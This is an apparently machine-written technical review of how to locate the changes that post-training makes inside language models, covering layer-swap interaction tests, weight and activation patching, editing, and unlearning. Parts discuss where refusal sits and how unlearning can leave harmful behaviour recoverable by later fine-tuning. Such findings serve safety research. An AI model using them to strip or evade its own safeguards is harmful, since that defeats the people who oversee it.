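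The source and receiving states came from two prompts in one model. To compare a base and a tuned model, a researcher could instead run both on the same prompt and use the difference between their states as $c_l$. The result would show how sensitive the behavior is to a push of fixed length in the direction that post-training moved the state. It would not show how far post-training moved it, so a layer that hardly changed could still appear very sensitive. The ordinary patch includes the distance moved, so the two curves are most useful together.

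## Do late-layer changes work without the tuned model's earlier layers?

If a layer's effect depends on the other layers, we can't assign it a unique share of the behavioral change. For example, suppose post-training the ten-layer "French" model still makes layer 2 write one unit of signal, but also retrains layer 9 to turn that unit into 20 units of push toward "Bonjour" instead of 10.

| Layer 2 | Layer 9 | Push toward "Bonjour" |
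|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0 |
| Base | Tuned | 0 |
| Tuned | Base | 10 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 20 |

Replacing layer 9 first adds nothing, because no signal reaches it. If layer 2 is already tuned, replacing layer 9 adds 10 of the total 20 units. Both results are correct. Those 10 units appear only when both changes are present, so no experiment can assign them to one layer.

The problem matters most for late layers because many measures single them out. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) decoded a next-token prediction after every layer and measured how far it was from the same model's final prediction. In six pairs of models, the tuned version settled on its final prediction later in the network. Putting tuned MLPs into the late layers of base models increased this distance over the last fifth of the network by 0.34 nats, while putting them into early or middle layers reduced it slightly.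 But Zhou warns that this doesn't show the late MLPs are a self-contained module, because they may depend on what earlier layers supply.

### The four-cell test

In May 2026, Zhou tested whether late-layer changes depend on the tuned model's earlier layers. The test splits each model into early layers and a late stack, then runs all four combinations of base and tuned parts. The late stack is roughly the last 40% of the network, or the last 13 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

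Both models first continue the same prompt until they disagree about the most likely next token. Let $t_T$ be the tuned model's choice at that point and $t_B$ the base model's. With the early state from model $e$ and the late layers from model $l$, the outcome is the logit margin, the difference between the two tokens' scores before the model converts scores to probabilities:

$$Y(e, l) = \text{logit}(t_T) - \text{logit}(t_B)$$

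Replacing the late layers has one effect after base states and another after tuned states. The interaction $I$ is the difference between them:

$$D_B = Y(B,T) - Y(B,B), \qquad D_T = Y(T,T) - Y(T,B), \qquad I = D_T - D_B$$

The interaction is zero if the tuned late layers add the same amount whichever model supplies the early state, and positive if they add more when the tuned model supplies it.

Zhou ran the test on five pairs of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using about 600 prompts on conversation, formatting and safety. Averaged over the pairs, $D_B$ was 0.759 logits and $D_T$ was 2.439, so the interaction was 1.680. The full difference between the tuned and base models was 4.991, which fixes the remaining cell:

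| Early state | Late layers | Margin relative to base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0 |
| Base | Tuned | 0.759 |
| Tuned | Base | 2.552 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 4.991 |

The late layers account for 15% of the total change if they are replaced first and 49% if they are replaced second. The early layers account for the rest, 85% or 51%. All four runs used the tuned model's final readout, but using the base model's readout gave almost the same interaction, 1.704. The interaction was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.25 in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral.

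Measuring the late MLPs inside the tuned model can be misleading. In the four smaller pairs, they contributed 0.986 logits of support for the tuned model's token there, compared with 0.136 from the middle MLPs and slightly less than zero from the early ones. But when the tuned late MLPs ran on states from the base model's earlier layers, they raised the margin by only 0.004.

The late layers' effect can even change sign. Zhou also ran the test on prompts from MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, with Gemma 3 4B in place of the 32B Qwen model. The tuned late layers then lowered the margin by 1.176 when they received the base model's states but raised it by 0.636 when they received the tuned model's states, an interaction of 1.812. A researcher who tested them only on the base model's states would have concluded that the late changes work against the tuned model's choice.

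Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a similar reversal between two stages of post-training. They compared how strongly a hint such as "I think the answer is B" pulls a model toward a wrong answer before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two versions moved each one 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. Swapping only the layers containing the heads that attend to the hinted option could move a version away from the other's behavior.

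Some changes may also depend little on the late layers. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and found that the weights that made judgments of authorship worse after SFT were in the early layers, and the weights that improved judgments of negated statements were in the middle layers.

### Mathematics training and instruction tuning

The size of the interaction depends on what the model learned in post-training. OpenMath2 is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, while Tulu 3 and Meta's Instruct model are general assistants built from the same base. The table gives the effect, in logits, of each model's late layers.

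| Tuned model | Prompts | After base states | After its own states | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | Mathematics | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| OpenMath2 | Instructions and formatting | 1.41 | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | Instructions and formatting | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Tulu 3, final | Instructions and formatting | 1.04 | 2.41 | 1.37 |
| Meta Instruct | Instructions and formatting | 1.02 | 2.07 | 1.05 |

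On mathematics, OpenMath2's late layers work about as well with the base model's states as with its own, so pretraining already produces the states they require. Mathematics prompts can still produce an interaction, since the assistants averaged 1.67 on the same kind of prompt. In a wider comparison of seven released descendants of this base model, interactions ranged from −0.54 to +2.20 logits, and the final Tulu 3 model had the highest.

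Further training alone doesn't seem to create the dependence. Zhou continued training the Llama base on code and on biomedical text, and the interactions on the main prompts were −0.002 and 0.018. The added training was mild, though, and improved prediction of new text in each field by less than 5%. The biomedical model did show an interaction of 0.283 on biomedical text.

In Tulu 3, the interaction grew during post-training. At the tokens where the base and final models first disagree, it was 29% of its final size at the SFT checkpoint and 84% after preference optimization. For OLMo 2, the figures were 40% and 85%. Choosing tokens by the final model's preferences could favor later checkpoints, but in Tulu 3 the checkpoints had the same order at tokens where the base and SFT models first disagree. Since each checkpoint includes all earlier training, these percentages don't isolate what preference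 optimization would do by itself.

Zhou suggests that an assistant's early layers must encode what kind of response a prompt calls for, and that the late layers then use that information. The released models aren't enough to establish this, because they differ in data, training methods and length of training.

### The same responses with different cues

Zhou ran a controlled experiment that removed most of those differences, training pairs of LoRA fine-tunes on identical target responses. In each pair, one model was trained with familiar natural-language instructions as prompts, and the other with invented codes whose meanings it had to learn.

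The invented codes increased the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The interaction increased in all six runs, though the amount varied with the random seed. A likely reason is that the base model's early layers already encode the meaning of an ordinary instruction but not that of a new code. Late layers trained with the codes would therefore lack a usable signal when the early state comes from the base model.

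The difference was in how much the late layers relied on computation that the earlier layers had learned alongside them. Comparing the LoRA update norms or the target responses could not have revealed this, because the norms were closely matched and the responses were the same.

### Could the hybrid runs create the interaction?

Two of the four cells combine parts that never ran together in training, so part of the interaction could come from unnatural hybrid states. The interaction grew smoothly as Zhou moved the early state from the base model's to the tuned model's, whereas it would probably have appeared abruptly if mixing simply broke the model. Changes of the same size with scrambled signs produced 31% as much interaction, so a disturbance without the right content explains some of the result but not most of it.

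Another possible cause is a mismatch in coordinates. Tuned late layers might fail on base states because training rotated the internal representation, even if those states contain all the necessary information. Zhou's checks included a Procrustes alignment of the states to test for this.

In a related experiment on five Llama descendants, Zhou took the main directions of the difference between tuned and base states and added them to the base state just before the last three layers. Adding 256 directions restored 63% of the margin the hybrid lacked, while random changes restored none. Directions from a different descendant also had some effect, so the missing information isn't entirely specific to one training recipe.

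The size of the interaction depends on where the network is divided. In the four smaller pairs, replacing only the last three layers preserved 52% of the interaction, and replacing only the last layer preserved 23%. The interaction therefore isn't limited to one division, but a figure such as 1.680 applies only to the division that produced it.

The size of the interaction also depends on which tokens are measured. In the same four pairs, it was 1.794 at the first disagreement and 1.005 at randomly chosen disagreements, which tended to come later and involve more content words. When each model wrote its own continuation for 4, 8 or 16 tokens, the interaction at disagreements was about 1.5. The interaction was positive in every case, but measuring only first disagreements overstates its typical size.

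Depending on the model, 31% to 60% of first disagreements came at the first generated token, where models often differ in how they open a response. The prompts also had no chat template, so the tuned models were not used in their usual format. A single token still affected accuracy on problems with exact answers, where a tuned model was correct about 16 percentage points more often when it continued from its own preferred token than from the base model's. The intact tuned model wrote those continuations, so the result doesn't show how a hybrid would behave over a whole response.

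There is little independent evidence so far. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) crossed the early and late layers of two Olmo-3-7B checkpoints, one after SFT and one after the final reinforcement learning stage. The test replaced states from one addition problem with states from another that had a different carry from the previous column. The interaction between early and late layers, measured at layer 27, was −0.025 nats, indistinguishable from zero. But this exploratory sample had only 15 pairs of problems, and the same patch had failed its main check on 64 controlled pairs. Both checkpoints had also been through SFT, so the test provides little evidence about whether late layers come to depend on earlier ones between the base model and SFT.

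### What averaging over replacement orders settles

One response to shares that depend on order is to average over the orders. This is the idea behind the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. Here the players are the early and late layers, and there are only two orders. The late layers' value is

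$$\phi_{\text{late}} = \frac{D_B + D_T}{2} = \frac{0.759 + 2.439}{2} = 1.599$$

The early layers get 3.392, so the shares are 32% and 68%. As *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) notes, Shapley values always add up to the total effect. They also avoid an arbitrary choice of which part to replace first, so they are useful for comparing models by a fixed rule.

The late layers' Shapley value of 1.599 is an average that doesn't predict the result of either swap. Moving the tuned late layers into the base model adds 0.759, while removing them from the tuned model subtracts 2.439. The Shapley value would be the same if the late layers added 1.599 to either model, with no interaction between them and the earlier layers. A developer deciding whether the late layers can work elsewhere therefore needs to see the two results separately.

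Giving the orders equal weight is a choice. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) describes a version that counts only orders consistent with known causes. Since a transformer runs its early layers first, one could apply this rule by replacing the early layers first, which would give the late layers 49% of the credit. But post-training usually updates all the layers together, so the order in which a model runs them need not determine how to divide the credit for training.

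Reporting the interaction separately avoids having to split it. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) does this for diseases with several causes, giving interactions their own share of the 100% total. Applied to Zhou's pooled results, this method would give the late layers alone 15%, the early layers alone 51%, and their interaction 34%.

Even these shares depend on the scale of measurement, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes for interactions in general. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the tuned model's token starts 4 logits behind the other. The early and late changes each add 2 logits to its margin, whether or not the other change is present, so they don't interact in logits. In probabilities, however, the late change raises the token from 2% to 12% if applied first, but from 12% to 50%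 if applied second. Both scales are valid, so anyone claiming that the layers interact has to state which one they are using.

Dividing credit among individual layers is much harder, because a 32-layer model has more than four billion combinations of base and tuned layers. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates Shapley values by removing layers from a single model. To save computation, it removes at most four layers at a time and samples mostly nearby layers, assuming that distant layers interact only weakly. A researcher would have to test that assumption before applying the shortcut to post-training, because the shortcut could miss a strong interaction between early and late changes.

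## Why do weight patching and activation patching name different components?

A component can be essential to a new behavior even if post-training never changed its weights. Training may change a few neurons, whose output then affects the behavior through attention heads that pretraining already built. Activation patching detects both the neurons and the heads, because it copies whatever passes through a component. Weight patching detects a component only if its own weights changed in a way that affects the behavior.

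Suppose post-training spread the change in layer 2 of the ten-layer "French" model evenly over ten neurons, each of which adds a tenth of a unit of signal. A researcher then patches one component at a time from the tuned model into the base model:

| Component | Recovery from copying its activation | Recovery from copying its weights |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron in layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head in layer 5 | 1 | 0 |
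| MLP in layer 9 | 1 | 0 |

Each neuron scores the same under both methods. But under activation patching, the head and the later MLP score higher than any single neuron because they carry the combined signal of all ten. The two methods therefore rank different components first, and neither ranking is wrong.

### How weight patching works

Sun and colleagues introduced weight patching in April 2026 to find the components that write a change. It scores one head or neuron at a time. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) had used a related operation, grafting, to search for a sparse set of fine-tuned weights that preserves the fine-tuned performance when copied into the pretrained model.

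Weight patching first requires defining the slice of weights that belongs to each component. For an MLP neuron, the slice is its columns in the gate and up-projection matrices and its row in the down-projection matrix. The columns determine when the neuron responds, and the row determines what it writes to the residual stream. For an attention head, the slice contains only the query and output weights. Sun and colleagues left out the key and value weights because heads often share them. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the 24 heads in each layer share eight sets of key and value weights, so replacing one set would alter three heads.

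An instruction such as "answer in capital letters" affects a whole response, so the score of a single token is a poor measure of success. Sun and colleagues' criterion was instead whether a particular internal state had formed. They gave the tuned model more than 400 prompts per task, with and without the instruction. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the resulting states at one token position to get an instruction direction $v$.

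To select a layer, they added each direction to the base model's states and kept the one that best restored the behavior. Their default layer, called the anchor, was layer 17 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 of 40 in Llama-2-13B. The criterion $F(M, x)$ is the similarity between model $M$'s anchor-layer state on input $x$ and $v$.

Finally, they copied the slice of component $c$ into the base model and calculated how much of the gap in $F$ this closed:

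$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{(c)}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{base}}^{(c)}$ is the base model with the tuned weights for $c$. The score is the usual recovery score, but it measures recovery of an internal state instead of the behavior. Copying the component's activation instead of its weights gives the corresponding score for activation patching, so both methods use the same input and criterion.

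### Multiplying the weight change by its gradient

Llama-3.2-3B has 229,376 MLP neurons, and patching them all took about 25 hours per task on three graphics cards. Sun and colleagues therefore used an approximation for most of their work on neurons. If $G(x)$ is the gap in the denominator above, and $p$ runs over the weights in the slice $\Theta^{(c)}$, the first-order score is

$$A_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{G(x)} \sum_{p \in \Theta^{(c)}} \Delta\theta_p \, \frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}\right]$$

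Each term multiplies the change in a weight by the gradient of the criterion with respect to that weight. For one input, the sum of these terms equals the norm of the weight change, times the norm of the gradient, times the cosine of the angle between them. A weight-difference norm includes only the first factor.

Suppose the gradient has length 2 for each of two neurons. The first neuron's weights move by 0.05, at a cosine of 0.5 to the gradient, so the sum is 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05. The second neuron's weights move four times as far, but at right angles to the gradient, so the sum is zero. The second neuron would rank higher by norm, although to first order its change has no effect on the instruction state.

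Unlike a raw norm, the score also stays the same when the up- and down-projections are rescaled in a way that leaves the model's behavior unchanged, because a rescaling that doubles a weight change halves the gradient.

### Shallow neurons and middle-layer heads

Sun and colleagues tested the method on six formatting tasks from IFEval. On the capital-letters task, activation patching favored heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching favored neurons in shallow layers. The top components from the two kinds of patching overlapped little. The same contrast appeared in all three Llama models.

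Disabling a few of the top heads from activation patching, located before the anchor, sharply reduced the tuned model's performance on the capital-letters task, but copying those heads' tuned weights into the base model recovered little of it. Disabling the shallow neurons from weight patching caused a larger loss, and copying their tuned weights into the base model recovered much more. A second task, adding a title, gave the same pattern in all three models.

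Sun and colleagues interpret this as three stages, with the source in the shallow neurons, routing in the middle-layer heads, and execution in the neurons after the anchor. The important heads in the tuned models attended far more to the instruction's tokens than the same heads did in the base models, which is consistent with a routing role.

Restoring the heads recovered little, but the test copied only their query and output weights, whereas activation patching selected these heads because copying their outputs helps. If those weights barely changed, restoring them could not have done much. The result therefore supports the claim that these weights are not the source, but it isn't a separate test of how the heads route the signal.

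The comparison between heads and neurons is also uneven. Sun and colleagues restored between 1% and 5% of each, but in Llama-3.2-3B, 1% of the neurons contains four times as many weights as 1% of the heads. It is fairer to compare neurons chosen by the two methods. When Sun and colleagues restored the top 5% of heads and neurons chosen by each method, the weight-patching set consistently recovered more of the instruction-following performance.

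### Do the neurons supply the heads?

To link the two sets of components, Sun and colleagues started with the top 20 heads from activation patching. For each head, they computed the direction of input change that would most increase the criterion. They then ranked neurons by how strongly each neuron's weight changes push the head's input in that direction, and compared the top 200 with the neurons that weight patching had selected directly.

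For the best-matching head, the overlap averaged 0.54 across the six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.57 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.54 in Llama-2-13B. Over all 20 heads, the averages were 0.34 to 0.37. Two random lists of 200 neurons would share well under 1%. The overlap varied widely between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best match ranged from 0.41 for writing multiple sections to 0.78 for capital letters. Lists of 5,000 neurons gave similar results.

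However, some overlap between the tracing score and the first-order score is built in, because both multiply the same weight changes by a gradient of the same criterion. A neuron in an early layer can affect the anchor only through the residual stream that later layers read. If the traced direction covers every route from that stream to the anchor, as it does in the formula as written, the chain rule makes the two scores identical for all neurons before the head. If it covers only the route through the head, the tracing score is one part of the first-order score.

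A stronger test would be to copy the neurons' tuned weights into the base model while holding the heads' outputs at their base values. If the recovery disappeared, the signal would have to travel through those heads.

### How accurate is the first-order score?

Sun and colleagues compared the top components under the approximation with those under exact weight patching, averaged over the six tasks.

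| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Time for exact neuron patching | Time for first-order neuron score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

In the largest model, the first-order approximation misses half of the neurons that exact patching identifies. Sun and colleagues ran exact patching on neurons only for this comparison, so the neuron rankings in the main analysis come from the approximation. It may still find the right region of the network, but it is weaker evidence about individual neurons.

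For activations, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces this kind of error to curvature in the score along the direction of the patch. Syed and colleagues found such curvature for one edge whose effect was badly overestimated. The effect leveled off as they moved the edge's activation toward the corrupted value.

The same problem can make an important neuron look unimportant. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0.1 to 1.1, and the amount it writes along the instruction direction per unit of activation also rises from 0.1 to 1.1. Its contribution grows from 0.01 to 1.21, an increase of 1.20. The first-order estimate adds the effect of each change on its own, $1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.2$, and misses the 1.0 that comes from multiplying the two changes.

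This may also affect Sun and colleagues' conclusion that localization depends mainly on the weights that form a neuron's activation. They recovered much of the neuron ranking from the gate or up weights alone, but much less from the down weights. However, the gradient for a neuron's down weights is proportional to its activation in the base model, so if the neuron is nearly inactive there, its down weights get a score near zero however much they changed.

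Attention is another source of error in first-order scores. *AtP* (2024) found that these scores often miss important queries and keys when a head already puts nearly all or almost none of its attention on a token, because the slope there is close to zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes another case, in which a head that attends less to one token must attend more to others. If those tokens supply similar information, the head's output hardly changes, so the slope is small even though the information matters. Sun and colleagues could patch heads exactly, which avoids these errors in the head rankings, but the scores of shallow neurons still depend on gradients that pass through attention.

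### What the three-stage account leaves open

The criterion favors early components by design. The anchor is a state at a middle-to-late layer, so nothing after that layer can affect it, and any later neuron gets a score of zero. "Source" therefore means the source of the anchor state. To study later layers, Sun and colleagues instead measured how closely the patched model's next-token predictions matched the tuned model's. By this measure, restoring neurons after the anchor also recovered much of the behavior. Post-training must therefore have made useful changes there too, so the execution stage isn't simply inherited from pretraining.

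The anchor has some independent support. Adding the instruction direction to the base model's states brought its performance close to the tuned model's, so the direction can cause the behavior. On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring by next-token predictions selected largely the same heads and neurons as scoring by the anchor.

The choice of tasks limits how far the account generalizes. Sun and colleagues kept six IFEval tasks because the others gave directions too weak for reliable analysis. This filter selects tasks in which a single direction at one layer can carry the instruction, which is also what the three-stage account predicts. The filter would have excluded an instruction that the model handles through several directions or by repeatedly attending to the prompt. None of the six tasks involves refusing harmful requests.

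Patching one component at a time can miss changes that work only together. Sun and colleagues saw signs of this in the shallow neurons, where disabling a small group caused a sudden collapse although no single neuron accounted for the behavior. Patching into the base model also has the order problem that Zhou measured between early and late layers. For example, in the version of the "French" model with a retrained layer 9, exact weight patching and the first-order score both give layer 9's change a value of zero. Grafting can do better because it evaluates a set of weights together.

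The head patches also omit key and value weights. A head may attend more to an instruction because its query weights changed, because its key weights changed, or because earlier layers now represent the instruction's tokens differently. The patches include only the change to the query weights. Sehanobish and Lovering's reinforcement learning runs suggest that value weights can matter too. Llama-2-13B would be a good model for testing patches that include key and value weights, since each of its heads has its own.

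Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge models, giving each expert more influence over the components where it scored higher. When they merged an instruction expert with a code expert, the result averaged 37.8 across six benchmarks, compared with 34.5 for the next-best method. Most of the gain came from IFEval. The scores are evidently useful, but the comparison didn't include shuffled scores, which would show whether the gain depends on matching each score to the right component.

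### Where a model carries a fact and where an edit works

Within a single model, too, a layer that carries information may not be a good place to change it. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer to edit in GPT-J predicted editing success far better than causal tracing did. Their main editing method, ROME, makes a rank-one change to the down-projection of one MLP. At layer 6, its default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero.

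This may be partly because ROME edits succeed at almost any layer. Their average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for stricter measures, such as whether an edit carries over to paraphrases.

Hase and colleagues then tried to make the edits more like tracing by erasing a fact, strengthening it, or training the model to give the right answer even when noise corrupts the subject. Across these tasks and four editing methods, adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in editing success. The relation was clearest when the edit used the same noisy input as tracing. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and only some happen to do so.

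Later work shows that whether localization helps choose where to edit depends on the editing method. In *Behemoth* (2026), which uses models trained on synthetic facts, activation patching pointed to the first block. ROME also worked best there, but fine-tuning worked best in the last blocks. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that its own editing method performed worse on random neurons than on the ones it selected, whereas ROME performed nearly as well without causal tracing.

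Localization can help choose a layer for a whole dataset, even if it doesn't help with individual facts. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), layers chosen by causal mediation, a form of activation patching, gave Gemma3-12B an overall editing score of 0.751, compared with 0.709 for random layers. Layers chosen by gradients scored higher, at 0.782.

For tuned models, these results mean that a peak in activation patching is not enough reason to train or freeze a layer. The peak may still mark where the signal takes effect. The results also don't refute weight patching, because it copies a change that training actually made, while an editing method computes a new change for whichever layer the researcher picks. Many layers might be able to hold a refusal, but post-training altered particular weights. Hase and colleagues also studied only short factual prompts in two pretrained models,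 so their findings may not carry over to refusals or instruction following.

### Edits that work at random locations

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same flexibility in truthful answering, a behavior closer to alignment. They tested Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned Llama model, on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They used probes to select the 16 of the model's 1,024 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative than doing the same at random heads, which seemed to confirm that the behavior was located there.

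When Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as training without restricting the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five each matched the full result on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The success of a trained edit is therefore very weak evidence that the behavior was located in the edited heads. This objection applies less to weight patching, which copies fixed values instead of searching for a change that works.

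Knowing which weights originally stored something may still matter for removing it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning (making a model forget selected information), describes experiments in which updating random regions worked as well as updating regions identified as storing the information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether such removal lasts. They trained models on the personal details of invented people and restricted the updates from each group of profiles to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the information was stored.

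The strongest standard unlearning method suppressed email addresses almost as well as an oracle that could change only the correct weights. But its changes hardly favored those weights, since a randomly chosen correct weight outranked a randomly chosen other weight 51.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the oracle. When Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other personal data, the oracle's version leaked the fewest forgotten addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, the standard method held up as well as the oracle. If harmful behaviors work like the email addresses, training a convenient layer could hide a behavior while leaving the weights that produce it largely intact, and later fine-tuning could bring it back.

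## What would a sound claim about location require?

Boglioni and colleagues could check whether an unlearning method changed the right weights because they had chosen in advance where to store each email address. Nobody has this information for a released chat model, so claims about where its alignment is rest on indirect evidence. Such a claim is useful only if it is specific enough that an experiment could prove it wrong.

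### What the claim has to name

"Refusal is in the middle layers" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the behavior and how to score it, the inputs, the two models, and the unit (layer, head, neuron or token position). It also specifies whether "where" means changed weights, different states, the effect of a swap, or the best place for further training. An example is "On direct requests for harmful instructions, the weight changes in the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 are enough to make the base model refuse."

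This example is a strong version of a claim in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, which copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. One pair is RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The other pair is harder to interpret because the paper says its safety-trained model descends from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, but lists plain Llama-3.1-8B as the comparison model. If the comparison model is the pretrained one, the weight differences include all of Meta's instruction tuning as well as the safety training.

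The unit of analysis also limits what a study can conclude about location. Sun and colleagues caution that their "source" components are sources only at the level of the heads and neurons they patched. A search over whole layers or single weights could give a different answer.

### From description to intervention

The evidence should start with a description of what changed: relative weight change for each matrix, cosine similarity, debiased CKA, and a local measure that gives both versions of a layer the same input. If a peak disappears under a different normalization, it needs no further explanation. Researchers who run the training themselves can add the equal-step control. But a description alone can't establish a cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that finding a feature only in the tuned model does not show that the model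 uses it. Training may also have rotated an old feature so that it looks new.

The next step is to patch in both directions, with the endpoint check to confirm that the patch works as intended. Laubrock did this for judgments of authorship in Apertus. Patching the SFT model's text states into the base model reproduced part of the difference between the models, and the reverse patch removed 30% to 64% of it from the SFT model at layers 4 to 12. The uncertainty intervals excluded zero in both directions at layers 8, 10 and 12, which is good evidence that the text states at those layers carry part of the change. From layer 14 on, patching the text states had no effect in either direction.

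*Localizing Safety Alignment* copied weights only from the safety-trained model into the other model, so it doesn't show whether the safety-trained model would stop refusing without its changes in layers 8 to 11. If copying in the opposite direction gives a different result, the four-cell test from *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) can show whether these layers depend on changes elsewhere.

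### Random controls that differ only in location

Copying any five tuned layers into a base model may change its behavior. To show that five particular layers matter more than others, a researcher has to compare them with random sets of five other layers. The random sets should have the same number of parameters and a similar relative weight change. Otherwise, the chosen layers may have a larger effect only because training changed their weights more.

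*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) trained LoRA adapters in different regions of Llama-3.1-8B and matched parameter counts by either raising the rank of the regional adapters or lowering the rank of the all-layer adapter. A LoRA adapter's size is proportional to its rank times the number of layers it covers, so rank 64 in 8 layers has about as many parameters as rank 16 in 32 layers. The main differences between regions largely remained after matching, so adapter size alone could not explain them.

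A second control scrambles the weight change within the same layers. Shuffling the entries of each matrix's change preserves its Frobenius norm, but usually lowers its spectral norm if the real change is close to rank one. A stricter version keeps the singular values and replaces the singular vectors with random ones, which preserves both norms. If the scrambled change works as well as the real one, the effect comes from disturbing those layers rather than from the specific change made in training.

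Comparisons of activation patches need to control for layer as well as norm. Matching norms equalizes the size of the interventions, but in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that one method's apparent advantage reversed once they also applied both interventions at the same layer.

### Putting a number on concentration

Let $R(C)$ be the recovery score after copying the tuned weights of a set of layers $C$ into the base model. A simple measure of concentration is the size of the smallest set that closes 80% of the gap:

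$$k_{80} = \min\{\,|C| : R(C) \geq 0.8\,\}$$

The 80% threshold is a convention, so researchers should choose it before they see the results. They should also report how much of the behavior random sets of the same size recover. If $k_{80}$ is 5 and random sets of five layers recover 10%, the change is concentrated. If almost any five layers recover 80%, the change is redundant, and a small $k_{80}$ gives no information about location. Researchers can also run the calculation in the other direction, by finding the smallest set of base layers that removes 80% of the behavior when patched into the tuned model.

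Finding the exact minimum takes a lot of compute, because a 32-layer model has 201,376 sets of five layers. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever layer helps most, gives only an upper limit on $k_{80}$. *Localizing Safety Alignment* ran such a search on RealSafe-R1-7B, dividing its 28 layers into seven blocks of four and copying only MLP weights. The test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, so each refusal closes 1% of the gap.

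| Blocks copied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals out of 100 | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 |

None of these sets reaches 80%. Even 80% of the effect of copying all the MLPs, which is 49 refusals, takes four of the seven blocks, or 16 of 28 layers. The best single block, layers 8 to 11, restores 13 refusals and the next best restores 11, so by this measure refusal is only modestly concentrated. The paper gives no results for random combinations, although seven blocks have only 127 combinations, few enough to test them all.

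Two other results weaken the case for layers 8 to 11. Copying all the weights in the second half of the network restored 44 refusals, while copying those in the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, restored 24. The block also came first in all six searches on smaller prompt sets, but two of those searches began with ties. In one, five blocks each restored 3 of 30 refusals. In the other, no block restored any, so the blocks were ranked by the number of other safe answers. The evidence supports calling layers 8 to 11 the most effective single block of MLP weights in this model pair, a much weaker claim than that refusal is located there.

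How concentrated a change appears also depends on the unit used to measure it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* recovered most of a fine-tuned model's performance by patching 16 directions at one layer. Those directions are a small part of the state, but the state at that layer can include the effects of weight changes in every earlier layer. Patching a set of coordinates chosen for their interpretability, which the study had linked to the task, raised the base model's accuracy by only one percentage point.

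### Seventeen heads and bad medical advice

A search over many components will usually find some that look important by chance, so the final test needs prompts that the search did not use. An August 2026 experiment ran such a test on a LoRA version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that gave harmful medical advice. The search ranked 1,008 attention heads and slices of MLPs by how much the fine-tuning had changed them, and used the ranking to pick 200 to test. It copied the activations of these components, one component at a time, from the original model into the harmful one and kept the components that moved answers to multiple-choice medical questions toward the safe option. It selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19.

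A judge that did not know which model had written each answer rated responses to 36 held-out questions. It rated 27 of the patched model's answers safe, compared with 3 of the harmful model's and 30 of the original model's, so the patch closed 89% of the gap. Accuracy on easy science questions stayed at 100%. This is strong evidence that replacing these heads' outputs can remove most of the behavior, though with 36 questions the patched model's true rate of safe answers could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 86%.

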